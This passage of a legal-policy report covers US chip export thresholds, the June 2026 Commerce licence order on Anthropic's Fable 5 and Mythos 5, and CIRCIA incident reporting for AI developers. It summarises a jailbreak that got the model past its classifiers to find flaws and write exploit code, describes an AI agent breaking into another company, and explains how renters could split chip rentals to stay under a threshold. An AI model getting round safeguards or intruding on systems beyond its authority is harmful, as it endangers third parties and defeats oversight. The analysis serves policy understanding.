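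The checks extend to the customers' own clients. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A supplier may therefore have to find out whether a data centre's customers train AI models and for whom, but not what those models can do. Suppliers keep most of the answers on file and do not automatically send them to the government, though BIS can ask for them.

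### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those numbers are half as long, so the TPP stays the same. TPP avoids the ambiguity in BIS's 2024 proposal on computing clusters, which didn't specify the length of the numbers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP.

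Dividing 12 million by 15,840 gives about 760 chips. TechCrunch's estimate was about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). To see what a developer could do with them in 90 days:

1. Divide 12 million by 16 to get the top speed with 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second.
2. Assume that the chips reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
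3. Multiply by 7.8 million, the number of seconds in 90 days, to get about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about one-fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal. At this rate, the chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. But training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could perform in roughly four months. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough computing power to train one of the strongest models of 2024 without triggering the new data-centre control.

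TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a rental lasts. Renting 7,500 H100s for a day exceeds it, but renting 750 for a fortnight does not, even though the longer rental performs more operations. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which are separate sites that share work as if they were one. But a developer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres and stay under the threshold at every one. The centres would probably count as linked if the developer joined them for a single training run, but it could use them separately to run a finished model for ten groups of customers.

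### Monthly reports on five countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to restricted users. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's own summary of the new destinations does not include. Suppliers do not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must report these transactions every month.

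The exporter must file these reports, according to Katten's fuller explanation and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that the duty also applies to anyone who ships the chips on from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a country. Katten's opening summary, however, says that the exempt American recipients must report.

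The National Law Review (2026) lists what each report must contain. Suppose that on 30 November 2026 an American server maker sold 10,000 H200s to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. The report might look like this:

| Required information | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | The server maker and the Malaysian subsidiary |
| Their ultimate parents | The server maker has none; the subsidiary's is the American cloud company |
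| Ultimate destination | Malaysia |
| Any additional end users | None |
| Classification, down to the paragraph | 3A090.a |
| Product name and SKU (the seller's stock code) | Nvidia H200, with its code |
| TPP | About 15,840 per chip |
| Quantity | 10,000 |
| Transaction date | 30 November 2026 |

Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so the server maker would have had to file this one the next day. If it had made the sale on 1 December, it would have had until 4 January.

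Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips, and therefore controlled, unless they can show otherwise. If the chip's designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, the rule removes two ways of showing this. In practice, the factory will often need a designer that BIS has approved or authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers from Israel, who cannot qualify as authorized and will need to already have BIS's approval.

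### Objections to the November rule

Lawyers who advise chip suppliers and data centres have raised several objections. The most serious is that BIS may not have the power to regulate the rental of computing power. Congress gave it authority over exports, and a chip in a Malaysian data centre does not move when its owner rents it to a new customer. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing that has not passed, which suggests that it thought it needed a new law. BIS's position seems stronger for new shipments than for chips that were abroad before the rule existed, because the government can attach conditions to the export of a physical object.

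BIS also says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It reads the earlier ban on exporting chips "for" a Chinese company as having always covered a foreign data centre if the Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to disclose voluntarily, which would tell it more about who rented what. However, BIS had not explained its interpretation clearly at the time, so a company that discloses may be admitting to something it reasonably thought was legal. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) raises a doubt about the future of "bare-metal" rentals, where a Chinese customer rents a whole physical server.

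Several important terms remain vague. The rule requires existing data centres to get a licence if they provide "significant" computing power, but WilmerHale notes that it does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day transition. The firm adds that data centres' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need, such as who their customers' customers are. A data centre could be unable to answer its supplier's questions through no fault of its own, and the supplier would have to stop shipping to it or apply for a licence.

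WilmerHale's lawyers also consider the threshold low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP. The White House equated that with about 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. An order of 760 chips is small for a data-centre business. But the threshold is less obviously low if the aim is to keep Chinese developers from training good models, since DeepSeek-V3 needed so little computing power.

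### What a government learns by counting chips

The case for hardware reporting is that chips are physical objects, sold mostly by a few companies in the case of advanced ones, and are therefore easier to track than model weights, which a developer can copy in minutes without a sales record. Anyone who wants to run 10,000 chips needs a seller, a building and a great deal of electricity. Hardware reports can also reach regulators before training starts. From the report in the table, BIS could calculate in advance that the subsidiary would be able to perform 10²⁶ operations in just under ten months.

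Ordinary sales figures are a poor substitute for reports of where chips end up. In 2025, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most of them go straight to other countries without entering Singapore. A report that names the ultimate destination and the buyer's parent company would show where such chips were supposed to go. Wong also said that his government tracks the chips that local data centres use and could help American officials check them. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA, which officials could compare with the exporters' figures.

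The reports are limited by what suppliers know, though. An exporter relies on the data centre's account of its customers, and the data centre may rely on a customer's account of its own clients. A Chinese company hiding behind an intermediary can deceive both. The presumption of knowledge gives suppliers a reason to ask questions, but the answers may still be false.

The reports also leave out most of what matters for frontier AI. Export rules do not apply to sales within the United States, so an American developer can buy 100,000 chips for a data centre in Texas without anyone filing an export report. The 2024 proposal would have covered that cluster. Even when chips go abroad, BIS learns who has them and, in some cases, who rents them, but not what models, if any, were trained on the chips. Adding a question about capabilities to the monthly form would not fix this, because the company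 that fills in the form sold the chips and has probably never seen the model.

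## Can export controls reach an AI model because of what it can do?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover software and technical information as well as goods, so they can apply to an AI model and not just the chips used to train it. The United States has twice tried to control models directly. In January 2025, it put the weights of some very large models on its control list, using training compute as the test. In June 2026, it ordered one developer to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two named models, apparently because of what those models could do. Neither control is still in force, and neither required anyone to report a model's capabilities.

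### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models, meaning models whose weights are not published. The entry applied if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Executive Order 14110 used for reporting. Sending such weights abroad required a licence, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. A companion provision extended the control to certain weights produced abroad using American technology.

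Published weights were exempt, since the EAR generally do not apply to anything the public can freely obtain. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, because there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is free to download. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one trusted partner in India, but not to post the same weights online for the whole world.

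The rule never had any practical effect on models. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed 4E091 and its companion provision in the chip rule of November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still included a control on model weights, but the government had promised not to enforce it. The control would have been of little use anyway, since people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights.

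### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer networks.

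At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as a customer in Toronto. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

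The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to a law-firm overview on Mondaq, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship information.

Lawyers call this kind of document an is-informed letter, because BIS uses it to inform one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without a public rule, and the government does not publish it. Commerce has fairly often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and has later turned some of them into public restrictions. Those letters usually concern particular customers or destinations. The Anthropic order applied to every foreigner in the world, a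 breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

### What prompted it

A few days after the release, the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

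Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said on the day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases.

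Anthropic later repeated the tasks with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The government has published no evidence of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and is also part of Commerce.

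Lutnick's letter justified the order by the risk that foreign military intelligence services might get hold of the models. According to Gizmodo, it did not mention cybersecurity, so it does not settle whether the models' capabilities prompted the order. A less flattering possible explanation is the government's dispute with Anthropic. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had refused earlier in 2026 to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The models' capabilities were probably part of the reason for the order, but nobody outside the government can say how large a part.

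### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

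Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if Commerce was considering who could use a model as well as what it could do, since only a few vetted American organisations had Mythos 5, while anyone with a credit card could have had Fable 5. It also means Commerce could not have decided which of the two to release from the underlying model's abilities alone.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. In a 30 June letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored access the next day. As worded,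 the letter ended the whole requirement, although S&P Global described the July position as a partial reversal. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on adding more.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the EAR), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required, so the government could use an is-informed letter to impose such a control. But the power applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In 2018 BIS asked the public whether it should treat AI as an emerging technology, but that request did not itself identify AI as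 one.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process, what the criteria were for lifting the order, and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that no other departments had done a review and that is-informed letters do not need one. He may well be right about is-informed letters in general, but that doesn't explain how Commerce met the conditions of this statute.

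The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that is very good at breaking into computers would interest them. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country.

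Commerce could reply that a ban on a few countries could be evaded, because a Chinese officer can open an account through a company in Paris. This is a reasonable argument for controlling foreign customers generally, but a much weaker one for locking out Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to fix the safeguards.

### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if something is exported. The easiest case is sending the weights to a data centre in Ireland, which would be an ordinary export. Letting a foreign employee in California copy them would probably be a "deemed export", the EAR's term for releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. But Anthropic's customers only send prompts to its computers and receive answers, and the weights stay where they are.

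In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website after the letter went out. An agency can change its position, but a private letter to one company is an odd way to overturn advice that a whole industry had relied on for years.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds further support for the companies in the regulations. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

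That last comparison matters because Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers without needing the weights. Harvard Law Review argues that if object code does not count as a release just because source code could be reconstructed from it, a chat with Fable 5 should not count as one just because it could be used for distillation. The comparison is perhaps a little generous to Anthropic, which has complained that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities in this way. But distillation requires questions in bulk, so at most it would justify controlling bulk use, whereas Lutnick's order applied to a single prompt.

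A different theory concerns the model's answers. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items, and they already control some technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for such software, that answer might be an export. This theory ties the law to what a model can do more closely than any other. But it would not obviously have helped Commerce here, because Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and he named no controlled item that the answers would help to make. The rules on intrusion software also exempt information shared to disclose and repair flaws, which is how Anthropic characterises most of what the jailbreak produced.

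Anthropic had a possible defence, since the EAR do not apply to software that its owner has published. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible because Fable 5 was so widely available. The defence seems weak, however, because Anthropic had let people use the model widely without publishing the model itself.

 Anthropic also could not easily argue both that answering prompts publishes a model and that answering prompts does not release it.

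Congress may eventually settle the question. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the cloud-computing bill that BIS supported, but it has not become law. The bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm from the order "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It asked the court to strike the order down, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control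 Reform Act.

The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, ended before any judge ruled on that argument. Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. It will also have fewer ways to sue than companies usually have against a federal agency, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary statute on judicial review.

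### A licence is not a report

Lutnick's order restricted who could use two models. It did not require Anthropic to tell the government what the models could do, and it set no level of ability at which other developers would have to report their models. If a rival had discovered on 13 June that its unreleased model could hack just as well, export law would not have required it to tell anyone.

The government learned about the jailbreak from Amazon's research, not through a reporting duty. According to a person close to Anthropic whom Reuters interviewed, officials had also tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, so they already knew a good deal about the model.

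The order did lead Anthropic to promise some reporting. On 30 June, the company said it would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. Steptoe describes these promises as conditions of Fable 5's return. Anthropic presents them as its own commitments, and they do not bind other developers.

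Kessler made the wider threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary scheme in the June executive order. A developer might respond by telling the government everything early. But it might also conclude that evidence of a dangerous ability gets a model shut down, and become more careful about what its testers write down and whom they tell.

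### Encryption: a working duty to describe a product

Export law already has a system in which companies describe sensitive technical features to the government and, in return, can usually sell their products abroad without an individual licence. It applies to encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The system works roughly like this:

1. The exporter checks whether its product uses encryption above a set strength. For the most common type, the line is a key longer than 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 56 bits allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ of them.
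2. If the product is covered but not especially sensitive, the exporter classifies it itself. For many such products, it must send BIS and the National Security Agency a yearly list with each product's name, model number, maker and classification.
3. If the product is more sensitive, the exporter first files a classification request and answers a technical questionnaire about the algorithms, the key lengths and how the product manages its keys. It can generally begin exporting to many customers 30 days later.
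4. For some of the most sensitive products, the exporter also reports its sales twice a year.

The more sensitive group includes encryption products with "penetration capabilities", meaning they can attack or disrupt networks. That comes close to a capability trigger. A company selling a hacking tool that contains encryption may have to explain to the government how the tool works technically before exporting it, even if nobody has misused it.

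BIS could design something similar for frontier models. It might let a developer export a model above some threshold if the developer first files its evaluation results, a description of its safeguards and any serious jailbreaks it knows about. The jailbreak section of the filing could borrow from a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

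Exporters can fill in the encryption questionnaire mostly by looking up the design, because engineers choose the length of an encryption key. The comparison with AI fails here because developers don't choose how good a language model will be at hacking, so exporters would have to test it. An AI version of the questionnaire would therefore have the same gap as BIS's 2024 proposal unless it also specified which tests to run and how much effort to put into them.

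The duty would also depend on whether remote use counts as an export. If it does not, a developer that keeps its weights on American servers could serve customers worldwide without exporting anything, and would have nothing to file. The duty would still apply to a developer that copied its weights to a foreign data centre. Either way, it would not cover models that a company uses only inside the United States, however dangerous they were.

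### The 0Y521 holding category

BIS could require such a report for frontier models only if the control list had an entry describing them. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. The Y stands for a letter that depends on the kind of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. To add an item, Commerce needs the Defense and State Departments to agree and must publish the listing. An entry normally lasts one year, but BIS can extend it.

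This would fix two of the defects in the Anthropic letter, since other departments would have to agree and every developer could read the rule. BIS has used the category for AI before. In January 2020, it listed certain software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry described the software's steps, from letting a user mark examples to detecting the object in new pictures. It set no accuracy requirement, so an exporter could classify its product without measuring its performance.

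A listing for frontier models could not avoid measurement so easily, because weak and strong models perform many of the same functions and differ mainly in how well they perform them. BIS would have to publish a level of hacking ability that developers could test against, whereas the threshold in the June executive order is classified. The listing would create only a licence requirement, so to get reports, BIS would have to add an exception for developers who file them, as it did for encryption.

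## What must critical infrastructure operators report, and are AI developers among them?

Export controls cover sending things abroad or giving foreigners access to them, so they don't require an American AI developer to report that hackers have broken into its network. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) probably will. It requires organisations in important industries to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But nobody has to comply until CISA publishes a final rule and sets a starting date, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so.

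### The sixteen sectors

In US law, infrastructure is critical if losing it would seriously weaken national security, the economy or public health. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013 lists 16 critical sectors, and AI is not one of them. The sectors are energy, dams, nuclear power and materials, water and sewage, chemicals, critical manufacturing, transport, communications, information technology, finance, health, food and farming, emergency services, government facilities, commercial facilities, and the defence industry.

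The critical infrastructure sectors cover far more than dams and power stations. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), cites official plans that count about 2.1 million farms and more than 935,000 restaurants and other food-service businesses in the food sector. Commercial facilities include casinos and zoos. CIRCIA applies to entities "in a critical infrastructure sector", which CISA reads to include organisations whose own property isn't critical. CISA argues that Congress could have used the directive's existing definition of critical infrastructure if it had wanted a narrower law.

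### Who would have to report

Under the proposal, an organisation in one of the sectors becomes a "covered entity" if it meets either of two tests. It meets the first if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business in its industry, which may be based on employees or revenue. For software publishers, the limit was $47 million in annual revenue when CISA made its proposal.

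The second test is a list of sector-specific criteria. It brings in smaller organisations whose failure would do a lot of harm, such as a rural hospital that provides the only emergency care for miles around or a water system that serves more than 3,300 people.

CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover more than 316,000 entities and produce over 200,000 reports by 2033, at a total cost of more than $2.6 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. That is less than one report per entity in about a decade. Much of the early cost would come from organisations working out what the rule requires. CISA defended the breadth by explaining that Congress had left it little freedom over which incidents to include, so it could get enough reports to spot patterns only by including many organisations.

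### What counts as an incident

To decide whether it has a "covered cyber incident", an organisation would work through roughly these steps:

1. Something must have put information or a computer system in actual jeopardy, without lawful authority. CIRCIA's definitions exclude an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually" does so.
2. It must have led to at least one of four results: a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system; a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations; a disruption of business; or unauthorized access that came through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or the supply chain.
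3. The covered entity must be the one that experienced it.
4. None of the exclusions may apply. The main one is for a good-faith attack that the system's owner asked for, such as a security test.

The first three results are reportable whatever their cause, so an operator must report a crude attack that stops a factory but not a sophisticated one that has no effect.

### Deadlines, contents and records

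The organisation has 72 hours to report, starting when it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. Under CIRCIA's main section, CISA cannot set a shorter deadline. An organisation that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to be a covered incident.

Suppose a company's engineers notice odd network traffic on Monday, and at noon on Tuesday they conclude that someone has broken in and done serious damage. The report is due by noon on Friday. If the company pays a ransom at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, a separate payment report would be due at 5 p.m. on Thursday, but the proposal would let the company cover the incident and the payment in a single report by noon on Friday. The company must then send updates until it tells CISA the incident is over.

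The report describes the affected systems, the dates, how the attackers got in, which flaws they exploited and what defences were in place. The company must also hand over a sample of any malicious software it has found and anything that would help identify the attackers. All of this is required only to the extent that the information is available.

The company must keep the relevant records, including system logs, messages from the attackers and any forensic analysis, for at least two years after its last required report. However, the proposal does not require anyone to create records they don't already have, so a developer that keeps no detailed logs of what its AI agents do would not have to start.

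CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report. If CISA has reason to believe that a company has failed to report an incident, its director can ask for information and, if no adequate answer arrives within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can sue a company that ignores the subpoena, and a court can punish it for contempt. Companies also have an incentive to report, because regulators generally cannot act against a company on the basis of facts they know only from its report, whereas CISA can pass facts it obtains by subpoena to regulators or prosecutors. In Wei and Heim's terms, CIRCIA is much more a system for learning than for punishment.

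### Where the final rule stands

CIRCIA gave CISA 18 months from its proposal of April 2024 to issue the final rule, which made it due in October 2025. Companies objected strongly that the proposal would cover too many organisations, flood CISA with trivial incidents, overlap with other federal rules and collect sensitive information from victims, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. In February 2026, CISA announced online town halls to hear more, and in May it published a further notice about them in the Federal Register (2026).

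In July the government set September as its new target (Covington, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). At the end of that month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). CISA sent the final text to the White House's regulatory review office on 1 October. MeriTalk (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November, and later that month the National Law Review (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027.

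That seems about right. A White House review normally lasts at most 90 days, so this one would end by 30 December unless the White House extends it. Rules this costly usually cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, so February is about the earliest realistic date.

Until then, private companies can report to CISA voluntarily. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for this, with questions about malicious software, insider threats and attackers' methods. MeriTalk notes that the form does not change who has to report.

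### Is a large AI developer covered?

A large AI developer would almost certainly be a covered entity if the final rule resembles the proposal. Developers sell software and computing services, which puts them in the information technology sector, and companies such as OpenAI and Google far exceed any small-business limit.

Most would also meet at least one of the proposal's four criteria for that sector:

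- The company knowingly supplies hardware, software or services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller.
- It sells or maintains "critical software", for example software that runs with special privileges or controls access to data.
- It makes, sells or integrates equipment or software that controls physical processes, such as valves in a water plant.
- It performs functions related to internet domain names.

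A developer with a federal contract meets the first criterion and would have to report any covered incident, including one unrelated to its government work. Anthropic is on a government blacklist and may lose federal customers, but its size would still make it subject to the rule. An AI agent that can install programs and change settings on a customer's computer might also count as critical software, because it has privileged access. The standard definition of critical software excludes software used only for research or testing, so an unreleased model would not qualify. This exclusion makes little difference to a big developer, because the rule applies to the whole company once it meets any one criterion, and a theft from its research network would count like any other.

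Small developers are the most likely to fall outside the reporting requirement. A laboratory with a few dozen employees and no product on sale yet might meet neither the size test nor the sector criteria, even if it had raised a great deal of money and used it to train a frontier model.

CISA could still narrow the rule. Developers with government customers would remain covered even if it dropped the size test. But if it limited the rule to owners and operators of critical infrastructure, as some companies asked, developers would have a much stronger argument that the rule doesn't cover them.

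### Four cases

The table shows how the definitions would apply to four invented cases if the developer is a covered entity and the final rule keeps the proposal's wording.

| What happens | Must the developer report it? | Must anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals its model's weights | Yes, within 72 hours | Perhaps its cloud provider, if the thief got in that way |
| Its agent breaks into another company | Probably not | The victim, if it is a covered entity and the harm is substantial |
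| Its tests show that a model can attack a power grid | No | No |
| Its staff conclude that a model is AGI | No | No |

**Stolen weights.** Weights are information on a computer system, so a thief who copies them causes a loss of confidentiality. The loss also has to be "substantial", but a developer would struggle to argue that the theft of its most valuable file was minor. If the thief got in through a compromised cloud provider, any unauthorized access would be enough. The 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes six months to notice the theft would have no duty to report it until then.

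Congress told CISA, when deciding which organisations to cover, to consider whether a break-in could expose "penetration testing tools or techniques" that would help someone disrupt infrastructure. A model that is very good at hacking is arguably such a tool.

The report would have to state what category of information the thief took and include information to help CISA assess any known impact on national security or public safety. A developer that knew the stolen model could shut down a power grid would arguably have to mention it. This is the closest CIRCIA comes to requiring developers to report a capability, and it would apply only after someone else had obtained the model.

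Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original model's answers, is harder to classify. The rival may have broken the terms of service, but it used an ordinary account and did not copy the weights. Under the proposal, an action that solely breaches consumer terms of service is not a cybersecurity threat, which suggests that CISA would not expect a report.

**When an AI agent breaks into another company**, as happened in 2026, CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the victim. If the agent steals records from a large hospital, the hospital must report it. If the agent carries out an equally thorough theft at a twenty-person design studio that isn't a covered entity, CIRCIA doesn't require anyone to report it.

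A hospital may also not know that the intruder was an AI agent. Its report must include any information identifying whoever it reasonably believes was responsible, so CISA would learn the developer's name if the hospital knew it. The developer could tell CISA voluntarily, with the same legal protection as for a required report.

The developer might have its own duty to report if the agent had also damaged the developer's systems on its way out. It would then be unclear whether an agent acts "without lawful authority" on its owner's network when the owner started it but did not intend what it did. The proposal was written with human attackers in mind and doesn't address this.

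Suppose the developer builds a replica of an electricity company's control network, and the model shuts it down in three out of ten attempts. The developer would have nothing to report, because it authorized the attack on its own replica and no real system was in jeopardy. The electricity company would have nothing to report either, even if the developer warned it, because nothing happened to its systems. If the developer ran the test on the company's real network with its permission, the exclusion for attacks that the owner requested would apply. If the model then got into a network whose owner had not agreed, that intrusion would be a case of the previous kind.

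CISA could not use its subpoena power to ask about the test results, because it must first have reason to believe that a covered incident or ransom payment has occurred, and a successful test does not give it that reason.

A staff memo concluding that a model is AGI does not put any computer system in jeopardy, even if the conclusion is alarming and correct. If hackers stole the memo, the break-in might well be reportable, but the report would be about the theft.

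Any changes the White House makes to the text would not affect the outcome of the last two cases, because CIRCIA itself requires the "occurrence" of an incident with certain harmful results and excludes even imminent ones. CISA can decide which organisations to cover and what counts as a substantial loss, but it cannot treat a capability that nobody has used as an incident.

### Electricity, banking and defence

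Some operators already have duties under older industry rules, which CISA used to help define the entities CIRCIA covers. For example, CIRCIA would automatically cover an electricity company that must already report cyber incidents under industry standards.

| Who reports | What triggers the report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of the high-voltage grid, under the reliability standard CIP-008 | An attack that compromises or disrupts important control systems, or an attempt to compromise them | One hour for an actual compromise; the end of the next day for an attempt | The industry's information-sharing centre and CISA |
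| Banks | A computer incident that materially disrupts the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours | The bank's main federal regulator |
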